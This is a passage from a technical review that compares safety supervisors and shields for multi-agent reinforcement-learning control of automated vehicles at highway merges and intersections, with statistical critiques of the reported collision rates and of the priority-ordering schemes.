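| Merging policy, no supervisor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 21.71 |
| Merging policy, eight-step supervisor | 0 | 0 | 22.73 |

Without the supervisor, Chen and colleagues' policy had a collision rate of 0.16 in dense traffic, lower than any learned rival's, so roughly half of the gap between MAPPO's 0.34 and the supervised system's zero comes from something else. None of the rivals had a supervisor, but they also all trained on a reward averaged over the whole road, which had already failed in dense traffic when Chen and colleagues tried it with their own method. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, but the supervisor was active during both training and testing, so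 the result does not show what adding it to a finished policy would do.

In medium traffic, MAPPO had a collision rate of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the unsupervised merging policy, even though MAPPO's reward was less suitable. A better learning algorithm may therefore provide some of the supervisor's safety benefit, at least when traffic is not too dense.

The MPC controller's collision rate of 0.40 is weak evidence about MPC in general. Chen attributes the collisions to noise in the simulator and to differences between the simulator and the controller's model of it, which matter more as traffic gets denser. But this controller also weighs avoiding collisions against keeping to the desired speed and path, and its only hard limits are on acceleration and steering. A controller that rejected every plan predicted to end in a collision might have done much better.

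### How much the tests can show

Chen tested each system "across 3 random seeds spanning 30 epochs". If this means 30 episodes for each seed, there were 90 episodes per setting. Some of the reported collision rates are 0.01, which fits that reading, because a single collision in 30 episodes in total would give a rate of 0.03.

If the true collision rate is *p*, the chance of getting through 90 episodes without a collision is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰. This chance is still 5% when *p* is about 3.3%:

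$$(1-p)^{90} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.033$$

Zero collisions in the 90 test episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.3% per episode. The episodes add up to at most half an hour of simulated traffic. A ramp with a crash in 3.3% of its 20-second periods would have about six crashes an hour. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a collision, far fewer than the 20,000 used to train each policy.

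The drop in collision rate from 0.16 to zero in dense traffic, or from about 14 collisions to none, is too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes. If the two systems were equally safe, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries. But this calculation treats all 90 episodes as independent, when they come from only three training runs, so a single bad run could account for most of the collisions.

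There is much less evidence for choosing between look-aheads. The difference between eight and ten steps in dense traffic is about three collisions. If both settings were equally safe and produced three collisions between them, all three would fall on the same setting about a quarter of the time. The difference is clearer when the results are pooled, with no collisions in about 270 episodes at seven to nine steps and around a dozen in the same number at ten to fourteen. Looking too far ahead probably does make collisions more likely, although this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and policies trained with different look-aheads may differ in quality. The thesis recommends eight or nine steps, but there isn't enough data to identify the best value that precisely.

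An earlier version of the paper reports different results. In dense traffic, its collision rate was 0.20 without a supervisor and 0.04 with a seven-step look-ahead, a setting that had no collisions in the later version. Between the two versions, MAPPO's rate rose from 0.16 to 0.34 and MAACKTR's fell from 0.50 to 0.18, which reversed their ranking. The earlier version showed no gain in speed in dense traffic, where the average was 24.50 metres per second with the supervisor and 24.60 without it. Some settings may have changed between versions, but both report a large drop in collisions with the supervisor, while only the later one reports a gain in speed.

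The experiment on collision penalties also has a problem. In medium traffic, a penalty weight of 200 gave no collisions and an average speed of 24.08 metres per second, exactly the same results as the eight-step supervisor in the same traffic. The unsupervised policy, trained with the same weight, had a collision rate of 0.07 and an average speed of 20.30. Chen and colleagues most likely ran the penalty experiment with the supervisor switched on. If so, the experiment does not show that a large enough penalty prevents collisions by itself. Supervised cars would also have crashed in 10% of episodes when the penalty weight was only 10, so the supervisor's performance would depend heavily on how careful the policy already was.

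The supervisor uses the same driver models as the simulator, which makes its forecasts unusually good, and running more episodes would not correct for this. If a real driver braked at 3 metres per second squared when the model predicted a steady speed, the car would be 3.8 metres from its predicted position after eight steps, about twenty times the error from the noise in the earlier example. The lane-changing model is also a poor fit for a ramp, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't account for the end of the merge lane, and some simulated human drivers are held up there unnecessarily. The tests therefore show that the supervisor can coordinate automated vehicles around predictable traffic, but they hardly test its response to a driver who does something unexpected.

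### More lanes and work by other researchers

Chen and colleagues also tried a road with an extra through lane, where vehicles can change lanes before and after the ramp. The supervisor needed no changes. The policy now observed eight neighbouring vehicles instead of five. The automated vehicles kept changing lanes for no reason, so the reward needed a new term that subtracts a fixed amount for every lane change.

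Chen reports that the system with the eight-step supervisor had no collisions at any traffic density on this road. In dense traffic, collision rates were 0.10 for MAPPO, 0.27 for MAACKTR and 0.40 for MAA2C. The supervised system averaged 20.95 metres per second there, faster than MAPPO at 19.65 but slower than the other two. Chen suggests that the extra lane made the task safer for the other methods by giving vehicles more room. The dense-traffic results for MAPPO and MAA2C fit this explanation, but MAACKTR's collision rate rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with the extra lane.

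These figures are weaker evidence of the supervisor's effect than the single-lane results, because the table of test results omits the unsupervised policy. MAPPO had no supervisor, and its collision rate still fell from 0.34 to 0.10 with the extra lane, so the extra lane alone might also have made the merging policy crash less often.

Several researchers at Trinity College Dublin have studied the same problem, but most did not repeat the test of the supervisor. In *Safe Lane-changing in Connected Autonomous Vehicles using Safety Supervisors*, Lenka (2022) built a separate lane-changing system and tried adding a control barrier function. Lenka concluded that none of the existing safety supervisors examined in the dissertation could be applied directly, because they must be told in advance which states are unsafe and how to recover from them.

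Rayanapati's (2024) dissertation, *Scalability of existing MARL Frameworks for Multi-Lane On-Ramp Merging of CAVs*, stayed closer to the original study. It extended the merging simulator to a two-lane ramp and compared three learning algorithms. MAPPO performed well with the extra lane, while MAACKTR and MADQN, a method that learns the value of each action, gave inconsistent results. Chen and colleagues also remark in their code notes that MADQN "does not work well". But the comparison concerns how well the algorithms learn, so it neither supports nor contradicts the collision rates measured with the supervisor.

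Hegde and Bouroche, in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, used the 2021 controller as a baseline in light and moderate traffic. They say that it uses priorities and predictions to avoid collisions, but they also call it a controller "without a safety shield", so it is unclear whether the supervisor was switched on. All the vehicles in their tests were automated, so the results would not show how well the supervisor predicts human drivers even if it was on.

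*A Collaborative Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changes* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2026) includes the supervisor by name in a later comparison. The supervised cars still collided in its tests, which used 7 to 11 automated vehicles and no human drivers.

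## The same kind of check for a single car

Chen and colleagues tested the merging supervisor's predictions and its priority order together, so their results don't show how much each contributes. A test with only one automated car can isolate the effect of the predictions, because there are no other automated cars to rank it against.

### One automated car among human drivers

Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps most of the 2021 design, including the forecasts of human drivers and the max-min rule for choosing a substitute. The car starts at random on the ramp or a through lane, and the merge lane is 80 metres long. Light traffic has 6 to 8 human-driven vehicles, medium traffic 9 to 12 and dense traffic 13 to 15.

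| Look-ahead | Collision rate, light | Collision rate, medium | Collision rate, dense | Speed, light (m/s) | Speed, medium (m/s) | Speed, dense (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.17 | 0 | 0.10 | 25.35 | 24.59 | 22.45 |
| 3 steps (0.6 s) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 26.63 | 25.75 | 23.36 |
| 7 steps (1.4 s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.47 | 25.51 | 25.01 |
| 9 steps (1.8 s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.33 | 24.99 | 24.50 |

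With a seven-step look-ahead, the collision rate in dense traffic falls from 0.10 to zero and the car drives about 2.6 metres per second faster. The paper's text gives 0.17 as the dense-traffic rate without the supervisor, but both results tables list that figure under light traffic.

Each rate comes from 30 test episodes, so the drop in dense traffic is only three collisions, which could be chance. Zero collisions in 30 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, nearly the rate measured without the supervisor. Across all three traffic densities combined, there were eight collisions in 90 episodes without the supervisor and none in 90 with the seven-step version. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so prediction alone very likely prevents collisions.

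In medium traffic, the three-step version had three collisions and the unsupervised car had none. Chance could easily explain this difference too. But a 0.6-second look-ahead also did little in Chen and colleagues' dense traffic, so neither study gives evidence that such a short forecast is enough.

In the 2021 tests, the higher speeds could have come from automated cars making room for one another more smoothly. That cannot explain the gain in speed here, because only one car has a supervisor. Liu and colleagues credit the supervisor and curriculum learning with making training more efficient, so the supervised car may have learned to drive better. Speed also matters for judging the collision rates. PPO, one of the rival learning methods, also had no collisions in dense traffic, but it averaged only 11.17 metres per second.

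A single-car test could also help show whether long look-aheads did worse in the 2021 experiments because of errors in predicting human drivers or because of the repeated-action assumption. With one automated car, only the errors in predicting human drivers remain. The single-car tests stop at nine steps, but collisions came back at ten in the earlier study. Running the same car with a look-ahead of ten to fourteen steps would be an easy way to find out which explanation is right.

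The max-min rule can make a car brake without accounting for the vehicle behind it, but this is also less of a problem in the single-car setting. There, the vehicle behind always has a simulated human driver, and IDM makes that driver brake hard when the gap closes. In the 2021 system, the vehicle behind could be another automated car whose policy was making it speed up.

### Choosing a better substitute

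Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, use a different test and a different substitute. Their "safety prioritizer" simulates the proposed action and calculates the time to collision with each nearby vehicle, which is the time until the two vehicles would touch if both kept their speeds. For example, a gap of 8 metres that shrinks by 3 metres every second gives 2.7 seconds. The action is unsafe if the time falls below a threshold. This test flags a fast-approaching car from further away than a fixed-distance test would, but it can pass two cars driving 3 metres apart at the same speed, because the gap is not shrinking.

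After a veto, the prioritizer looks for another action that passes the same test. Its name is slightly misleading, since it doesn't rank vehicles. During training, it picks among the remaining actions according to the current exploration policy, so the car keeps trying different things. In testing, it takes the safe action with the highest value under the learned policy. It chooses the action with the highest safety score only if every action fails the test. Valiente and colleagues avoid always taking the safest action because that could make the car too cautious and hold up traffic.

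This avoids the main flaw in the max-min rule. In the earlier example, that rule made a through-lane car behind a slower car brake into the path of a merging car. If the safety score is the lowest time to collision over a 1.6-second period, speeding up and slowing down both score zero because both end in a crash, while idling scores about 1.1 seconds. The prioritizer would choose idling whether or not 1.1 seconds clears the threshold.

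With the whole system, 0.2% of episodes among aggressive simulated drivers ended in a crash, compared with 3.1% for the best competing system. Valiente and colleagues predicted that switching the prioritizer off would cause more crashes, but they compared their system with other complete architectures, so the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the prioritizer's check.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, give a clearer picture of what a check adds. Their car starts on the ramp and has a 70-metre merge zone. To predict its own path, the "action shielding module" runs the proposed action through the same kind of controller that will steer the car. It assumes that every other vehicle keeps a constant speed. The module then looks for three situations:

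- The car proposes to turn left into a stretch of road that another vehicle will cover during the forecast. The module makes it slow down.
- The car has already merged and proposes to turn right. The module makes it idle.
- The car proposes to speed up or idle beside a vehicle that occupies the target lane. The module makes it slow down and look for another gap.

The first rule works roughly like a reserved zone. The module compares the car's position five steps ahead with every position the other vehicle passes through over the next ten steps. If a step is 0.1 seconds, matching the simulator's update rate, and both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second, the rule blocks a merge whenever they are within 12.5 metres of each other.

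The single-car check does not search for a substitute decision. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because the max-min rule also brakes in most cases.

The policy was already quite safe before Li and colleagues added the module. Its training kept a separate measure of collisions, risky positions and pointless manoeuvres below a limit. In dense traffic, its collision rate was 0.003 without the module, 0.010 with it, and 0.003 again after a further change to how the policy estimates future rewards. With 400 test episodes per density, these rates amount to between one and four collisions, so they don't show that the module affected the collision rate.

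The average cost fell from 0.23 to 0.02 in dense traffic. Some of that drop follows from the design, because the module blocks the same kinds of action that the cost counts. For example, the module blocks turning right after merging, which is a pointless move, but blocking it may not prevent many collisions.

Li and colleagues argue that their collision rates cannot be compared with those of Chen and colleagues because the roads and tasks differ. The small number of test episodes in some studies is another reason not to compare the rates. A system with a true collision rate of 0.005 would get through 90 episodes without a crash almost two times in three, and through 30 episodes about six times in seven. The smaller studies recorded no collisions, but their true rates may be as high as the one measured here, or higher.

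### Several hazards for one car

A single car may have to avoid several things at once. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) gives a car in a simulated parking lot a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian. Each shield allows certain throttle and brake actions, and the car may use only those that every shield allows. Modelling one pedestrian at a time keeps the calculations small.

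A shield accepts action *a* in state *s* if

$$P_{\max}(\text{avoid} \mid s, a) \ge \lambda \, P_{\max}(\text{avoid} \mid s)$$

The left side is the highest achievable probability of avoiding this pedestrian over a fixed number of steps after taking the action. The right side is the highest probability achievable with any action, multiplied by a threshold λ between 0 and 1. Each shield therefore always accepts the best available action, which may still be dangerous. If the best available action has a 50% chance of avoiding the pedestrian and λ is 0.9, the shield also accepts an action with a 45% chance.

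The lists may have no action in common. For example, the car might be able to avoid one pedestrian only by accelerating and another only by braking. The design doesn't specify what the car should do in that case. Cano Córdoba never encountered it in the experiments, because braking hard is usually safe at parking-lot speeds wherever the pedestrians are. A car on a highway with another vehicle close behind has no such dependable fallback, so the designer would have to decide in advance which hazard takes precedence or which action does the least harm.

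An action on every list can also lead to trouble later, because each probability assumes that the car will go on to do whatever best avoids that one pedestrian. Two shields might both accept slowing down now, one because the car could then stop and the other because it could then speed up again, but the car can't do both.

The tests compared the shields with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians. Adding the shields cut the share of time the emergency brake was active from 19% to 8%. Using the shields alone reduced average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 1.00 to 0.65 metres per second cubed. The average distance to the nearest pedestrian stayed at about 4 metres. The thesis gives no collision counts for these tests, so the results mainly support the claim that the shields make driving smoother.

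Another option is to rank the hazards, as *PoSafeNet* (2026) does by putting one car's safety constraints in order. In simulated drives past two obstacles, the car completed every run without a collision under one fixed order, but only 41% of runs under the wrong order. The ranking determines which constraint the car deals with first, but not which of two cars should give way. That question arises only when the supervisor can command both cars.

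### Several cars that could each give way

Two automated cars may each be able to resolve the same conflict by giving way. They can end up waiting for each other if both do, or may crash if neither does. A priority order determines which car gives way.

In *CoSafe*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ordered and unordered substitution on the same task. In their system, a roadside unit collects the automated cars' planned paths, predicts how all road users will move over the next three seconds and replaces the paths of cars it flags as unsafe. They tested it on 46 simulated routes that include intersections, merges and lane changes. Each route has two to eight automated cars, along with human-driven vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For this comparison, every automated car used the same learned driving system, TCP.

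Wang and colleagues kept the perception and hazard checks the same and changed only how the flagged cars received new paths:

| Choice of substitutes | Collisions | Deadlocks | Routes completed without fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 21 | 4 | 50% |
| Each car picks its own | 82 | 1 | 48% |
| Cars brake for a random time | 26 | 8 | 63% |
| Fixed priority order | 18 | 2 | 76% |
| Joint search | 2 | 1 | 83% |

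In the priority version, the car due to enter the contested stretch first takes its best path. The next car takes its best path that does not conflict with the first car's, or brakes if there is none. There were 18 collisions with this ordering, compared with 82 when each car chose for itself. Cars choosing independently collided more often because a path could look safe until another car received a path through the same space.

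The priority version still had almost as many collisions as the cars with no supervisor. Its main advantage was completing more routes without fault. In this test, priority ordering mostly undid the harm caused by uncoordinated substitution.

Unordered checks do not always cause so many crashes. Wang and colleagues also tested ARGUS, an earlier supervisor that controls each car separately. With TCP, it had 10 collisions, fewer than the priority version. Across three driving systems, ARGUS cut collisions from 296 to 61, but deadlocks rose from 14 to 40 because cars gave way without knowing what the others would do. ARGUS differs from the roadside system in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about ordering than the one in the table. It does suggest that a cautious check in each car can prevent many collisions but cause more deadlocks.

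The results from Valiente and colleagues also suggest that cooperation can come from the policies themselves. Their system runs an unranked check in each of up to four automated cars, which cannot share their intended actions. Among aggressive drivers, 0.2% of episodes ended in a crash when all the automated cars had learned to value other drivers' progress, compared with 24.1% when only one had and the others drove selfishly. The check was apparently active in both cases, so checking each car separately did not make up for the missing cooperation.

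Neither study tests the 2021 priority score. Wang and colleagues rank cars by when they will reach the contested stretch, and their substitutes are complete paths instead of single actions. Testing the score directly would mean running the 2021 supervisor with its order shuffled, and then with no order.

The joint search also weakens the argument that a fixed order is needed to save computing time, at least for small groups. It starts with the car that has the fewest possible paths, much as a priority supervisor might start with the most urgent car. But if a later car has no compatible path, the search goes back and changes an earlier choice. It also drops any partial combination that scores worse than the best complete one so far. Generating and selecting the new paths took 50 milliseconds on average, and about 80 or less in 95% of cases. That would fit within the 200 milliseconds between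 decisions in the merging system, although the search covers only flagged cars and a short list of paths for each.

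## An intersection supervisor that ranks vehicles by attention, and other ways to choose the order

The 2021 priority score works only at a ramp, because two of its three main terms depend on a car's position on the merge lane. At an intersection without traffic lights, cars arrive from several directions and no lane ends. In *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024) use a supervisor they call a safety inspector. It still checks automated vehicles one at a time, but it takes the order from the learned policy itself.

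In the main test, four automated vehicles, one from each direction, cross a single-lane intersection among a varying number of human-driven vehicles. Each automated vehicle follows a fixed route, so its policy controls only speed.

### How attention becomes a rank

An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that learns how much weight to give each of its inputs. Here the inputs are the nearby vehicles, with their positions, speeds and headings. The network turns the deciding vehicle's data into a list of numbers called a query, and every vehicle's data into a list of the same length called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that vehicle gets:

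$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *w_ij* is the weight that vehicle *i* gives vehicle *j*, *q* and *k* are the query and the keys, and *d* is the length of the lists. The weights that each vehicle gives add up to 1. Training adjusts the queries and keys along with the rest of the policy, so the weights move toward values that help the vehicle earn more reward.

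The inspector reuses these weights to rank vehicles. For each automated vehicle, it keeps up to five others that are within 40 metres and have a weight above a threshold. It adds up the weights that each vehicle receives from all the automated ones, and the vehicle with the largest total ranks first. If a car receives weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 from three other cars, its total is 1.3, and it ranks ahead of a car with a total of 0.9.

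Two errors in the paper could mislead anyone coding this. The threshold is 0.5 in the text but 0.05 in the list of settings. The right value is almost certainly 0.05. A vehicle can give at most one other vehicle a weight above 0.5, so with that threshold the limit of five would never matter. The pseudocode also keeps vehicles more than 40 metres away instead of closer ones.

Liu and colleagues call the ranks levels, a term from level-k reasoning, which models how people anticipate one another. A level-0 driver acts without considering anyone else. A level-1 driver assumes that all others are level-0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 driver responds to level-1 drivers, and so on. In a level-k model, the levels would determine which cars respond to which. In the inspector, a level only labels a vehicle's place in the order, and the algorithm never computes a best response.

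### Counting conflicts

Starting with the highest-ranked automated vehicle, the inspector simulates the proposed action for five steps. The other automated vehicles send their planned paths, and IDM predicts the paths of the human-driven ones. If the vehicle's path conflicts with another, the inspector tries the alternative actions and counts the conflict points among all predicted paths in the intersection. This count is the conflict index, *CI*. Replacing action *a* with *a*′ improves it by

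$$SED(a, a') = CI(a) - CI(a')$$

where *SED* stands for "safety enhancement degree". The inspector picks the action with the largest improvement. If speeding up would create three conflict points and slowing down only one, it picks slowing down, even though one conflict remains.

The count includes vehicles behind, so this rule avoids the blind spot that can make the merging supervisor brake in front of a following car. But the rule ignores distance and time, so missing another car by ten centimetres counts as no conflict, and a crash at the next step counts the same as one at the end of the forecast.

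The pseudocode also does not make clear whether the order matters. It stores the corrected actions in a separate list and does not specify whether a corrected vehicle sends out its new path before the next check. If the new path isn't sent, the inspector compares every vehicle with the others' original plans, and the result is the same in any order. Two cars on crossing paths might then both brake for each other.

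The inspector's forecasts of human drivers are probably worse here than in the merging tests. IDM models only how a driver follows another car, not whether the driver will yield to a car crossing the road. The forecasts also leave out the simulated human drivers' collision-avoidance routine.

### Results with and without the inspector

Liu and colleagues ran three versions of the system in 100 random scenarios each. A run was a success if all the automated vehicles reached their destinations without a collision. They also measured post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a shared spot and the next arriving there. The baseline, MADDPG, is a standard method for training several policies together.

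| Version | Success rate | Post-encroachment time, one driving style (s) | Post-encroachment time, mixed styles (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 44% | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| With attention, no inspector | 72% | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| With attention and inspector | 86% | 3.61 | 3.59 |

Adding the inspector halved the failures, from 28 to 14. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur less than 2% of the time. Attention alone cut failures by more, from 56 to 28. The inspector was also active during training, so part of its benefit may come from a better-trained policy.

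The inspector also nearly doubled the post-encroachment time. Slower driving alone doesn't explain this, since the version with attention but no inspector had the lowest average speed. The increases over MADDPG are 178% and 109%. The paper reports them as 64% and 52% because it divides by the new value instead of the old one.

About one scenario in seven failed even with the inspector. The full system succeeded in 84.5% of runs at a two-lane intersection and 82.0% at a three-lane one. Running on automotive control computers connected to a simulator, it made 20 decisions a second and succeeded in 83.1% of runs. These tests did not include a version without the inspector.

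### Whether attention shows who should go first

The argument for ranking by attention is that a vehicle that attracts more attention is more important or more dangerous, so it should have the right of way. Liu and colleagues give no direct evidence for this. They did not test the inspector with a random order or any other ranking, so the attention order may have contributed nothing to the 86% success rate. They also acknowledge that how to interpret attention weights still needs research.

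The argument is open to doubt because training rewards the network for choosing good actions, and a car can matter to that choice without needing to go first. A car that could easily stop and let everyone through might receive as much attention as one that can't stop in time. The total attention a car receives also depends on how many automated vehicles are nearby, because each vehicle gives out the same total weight whether or not it is in danger. A car in the middle of a group can therefore outrank a car at the edge that is about to crash. Early in training, before the network has learned what matters, the ranking is close to arbitrary.

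Guo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, returned to the hand-set merging score. The share of time steps with a collision fell from 0.03 to 0.01 in their busiest traffic, and from 0.09 to 0.04 with a mix of driving styles. Speed also fell, by 2.0 and 2.5 metres per second respectively. The baseline had neither the shared plans nor the safety check, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers did not test another order either.

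### When the first approval leaves the next car stuck

The order can decide whether a safe solution exists at all. Take two automated cars, one on a 100-metre merge lane and one on the only through lane, with a human-driven car ahead. All three are 5 metres long, and positions are measured from the start of the merge lane:

| Car | Rear bumper | Front bumper | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp car | 35 m | 40 m | 25 m/s |
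| Through-lane car | 44 m | 49 m | 22 m/s |
| Human-driven car | 55 m | 60 m | 20 m/s, steady |

The ramp car proposes to merge behind the through-lane car at its current speed. The through-lane car was speeding up at the last step and proposes to continue. Cars speed up and slow down at 3 metres per second squared. The look-ahead is 1.6 seconds, and any gap under 2 metres counts as a conflict.

Suppose the supervisor checks the ramp car first. If the through-lane car keeps speeding up, the gap between them never falls below 2.5 metres, so the supervisor approves the merge. The through-lane car then has these options:

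| Action of the through-lane car | Smallest gap ahead | Smallest gap behind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | −1.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Idle | 2.8 m | −0.8 m |
| Slow down | 5.3 m | −4.6 m |

Every action ends in a collision with either the human-driven car or the merging one. Forecasting from current proposals instead of previous actions would not help, because the through-lane car does propose to speed up, and the supervisor would approve the merge based on that proposal before vetoing it.

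In the reverse order, the supervisor checks the through-lane car first and vetoes its choice to speed up. That car can idle instead because the ramp car is still in its own lane. The supervisor then vetoes the merge, and the ramp car slows down. After 1.6 seconds, the ramp car is 3 metres behind the through-lane car and travelling slightly slower, with 24 metres of merge lane left. Both cars have had a safe action available throughout, and the ramp car can still merge.

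The 2021 score could put either car first here. If the program counts the through-lane car as the car ahead of the ramp car, the ramp car goes first, but if it counts only cars on the merge lane, the through-lane car goes first.

### What robotics research has proved about fixed orders

This weakness has been known since the method was introduced. In *On Multiple Moving Objects*, Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez (1987) gave each moving object a priority and planned the motions in turn, each avoiding those already planned. They warned that an early choice could leave a later object without a solution. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) attributes the method's speed to the same cause, which is that the planner normally does not revise earlier plans.

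*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) proved that some solvable problems can't be solved by planning in any fixed order. For example, two robots may need to swap places in a corridor where each has to move out of the other's way. Whichever robot plans first heads straight for its goal and blocks the other. The highway equivalent is a merge that needs two through-lane cars to make room together.

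Other problems can be solved in only one order. Suppose a corridor has five cells and a side bay next to the middle one. The first robot wants to go from one end to the other. The second starts in the middle and wants to reach the cell right in front of the first. If the second robot plans first, it moves there and permanently blocks the corridor. If the first robot plans first, the second waits in the bay until it has passed. Sometimes even the right order fails, because the robot that plans first picks the wrong one of two equally short paths.

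Changing the order as the robots move solves more of these problems, but not all of them. Scheffe, Kahle and Alrifaee (2025) proved in *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning* that some remain unsolvable because the top-ranked vehicle always takes the action that is best for itself. This kind of planner will not find a solution that requires that vehicle to take an action that is worse for it.

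Ma and colleagues showed that any order works if every robot can wait at its start and at its destination for as long as needed without blocking anyone. An intersection with stop lines nearly meets this condition. In *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection* (2014), a controller admits a car at the lowest priority if it can cross at full throttle; otherwise, the car stops at the line. Under a related scheme in *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014), any set of priorities is feasible as long as it contains no cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. There is no such guarantee on a highway ramp, because moving cars can't simply wait.

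### What it would cost to try other orders

Five vehicles can be ordered in 120 ways. Chen measured 28 milliseconds per pass in dense merging traffic, so trying every order would take about 3.4 seconds, but the supervisor has only 0.2 seconds.

Many of these orders are equivalent, because the order of two vehicles matters only if they could collide. Scheffe and colleagues show that the number of distinct orders equals the number of ways to choose which vehicle goes first in every such pair without creating a cycle. If five vehicles drive in single file and each could collide only with its immediate neighbours, there are four such pairs and 16 distinct orders. Trying all 16 would still take about 0.45 seconds.

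A search can also set priorities only where they are needed. Ma and colleagues' Priority-Based Search starts with no order. When two robots' paths collide, it gives one robot priority, and it tries the reverse if that doesn't lead to a solution. On a large game map with 100 robots, it needed about five such rounds on average and took 0.14 seconds. With 600 robots, it took 35 seconds. These cases were relatively easy because robots disappeared when they reached their destinations. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially.

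A merging supervisor could use a simpler version, in which it moves any vehicle that has no safe action to the front of the list and runs the pass again. In the example with the ramp car, one extra pass would find the order that works and take roughly 28 milliseconds. The 200-millisecond interval allows several such passes, but not enough to guarantee a solution.

Scheffe and colleagues found a way to test several orders in almost the same time as one. When three vehicles plan in sequence on their own computers, each is idle for two thirds of the time. Their method uses the idle time to plan for two other orders, and the vehicles then adopt the order with the lowest total cost. They tested it on a simulated road network with an intersection, a highway and ramps, in 50 random set-ups per group size. The table gives the share of runs without a deadlock:

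| Way of choosing the order | 10 vehicles | 15 vehicles | 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by vehicle number | 94% | 82% | 54% |
| Random, new at every step | 94% | 88% | 60% |
| Most potential collisions first | 98% | 84% | 54% |
| Several orders at once | 100% | 98% | 86% |

With 20 vehicles, putting the cars with the most potential collisions first worked no better than going by vehicle number, which shows that a sensible-looking hand-set score can add nothing. With five vehicles, every method avoided deadlock in at least 98% of runs, so the order may matter less in groups as small as those in the merging tests. But these runs measured deadlocks instead of collisions, and all the vehicles were automated.

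The method also ran on ten small vehicles in a laboratory. Planning took a median of 72 milliseconds and at most 111, within time steps of 200 milliseconds. The researchers kept planning this short by limiting the vehicles to two groups that planned one after the other. *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (Xu, Scheffe and Alrifaee, 2024) had introduced this limit, which cut the number of planning stages by about 64% in simulation. Testing several orders also requires more messages. In a simulation with 20 networked computers, the longest communication delay rose from 33 to 157 milliseconds.

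Changing the order too often can cause needless braking, as when a car starts to brake for a higher-ranked one and the two then swap ranks. Scheffe and colleagues were surprised to find that a constant order sometimes gave better driving than one that kept changing. The random term in the 2021 score could make cars with nearly equal scores swap ranks in this way. Keeping the previous order unless there is a clear reason to change it would probably help.

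### Learning the order

A system can also learn which order works. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) does this for warehouse robots, using a fast planner that plans for one robot at a time in the learned order. In *XP-MARL*, Xu, Sobhy and Alrifaee (2024) do the same for road vehicles. They object that the hand-set merging priorities apply only to merging and may rank vehicles badly in unforeseen situations.

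In their system, each vehicle has two learned policies, one that produces a priority score and one that chooses a driving action. The highest-scoring vehicle chooses its action first and sends it to the others, and each later vehicle takes into account the actions of the higher-ranked vehicles it can observe. This coordinates the vehicles' choices, but no supervisor checks them, so a vehicle can still choose an action that leads to a crash.

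A game shows why vehicles can do better by choosing in order than by predicting what others will do. Two vehicles drive towards each other. They earn 10 points if only one swerves and 5 if they swerve to different sides, but lose 10 if they collide. If each correctly predicts that the other intends to go straight, both swerve, and they either earn 5 points or collide. If one vehicle commits first and announces its choice, the other can pick the response that earns 10.

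Xu and colleagues trained the policies with four vehicles at an intersection and tested them with 15 on a larger map that also had a highway and ramps. Each version drove for 32 one-minute runs. The collision rate here is the share of time steps with a collision, so it is not comparable with the per-episode rates from the merging tests. The paper gives the baseline's median rate and the reduction for each version, from which the other rates follow:

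| Version | Reduction in collision rate | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no order | – | 1.09% |
| Vehicles predict one another's actions | 12.8% | 0.95% |
| Random order | 22.0% | 0.85% |
| Learned order, noisy messages | 35.8% | 0.70% |
| Learned order | 84.4% | 0.17% |

The learned order reduced average speed by only 2.2%. The study also compared it with a random order, which the merging and intersection studies did not do. Vehicles in the random order announced their actions too but had five times the collision rate, which suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing a good order. However, the paper describes only one trained model per version, so some of the difference could come from a lucky training run.

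The learned order alone is still far from safe. A rate of 0.17% means about two time steps with a collision in every minute of driving. Noise in the messages removed more than half of the improvement. Low-ranked vehicles must also wait for every vehicle ahead of them to decide, which could become a problem in large groups. A supervisor that vetoes unsafe actions could use the learned scores instead of hand-set ones, but Xu and colleagues did not test this combination.

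## Barrier-function shields compared with the priority supervisor in dense traffic

A better checking order can keep a car from getting stuck, but no order lets the merging supervisor guarantee safety. In *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, Hegde and Bouroche objected in 2024 that the supervisor cannot ensure safety because it relies on predictions. They later added that it is hard to scale because it needs a central server to monitor the cars. They have since built two shields that run in every car and correct its speed command, and in 2026 they tested both against the priority supervisor.

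### A limit on how fast the gap may shrink

Both shields use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the traffic state that is nonnegative when the state is safe. For a car that follows another, it is

$$h = d - \tau v$$

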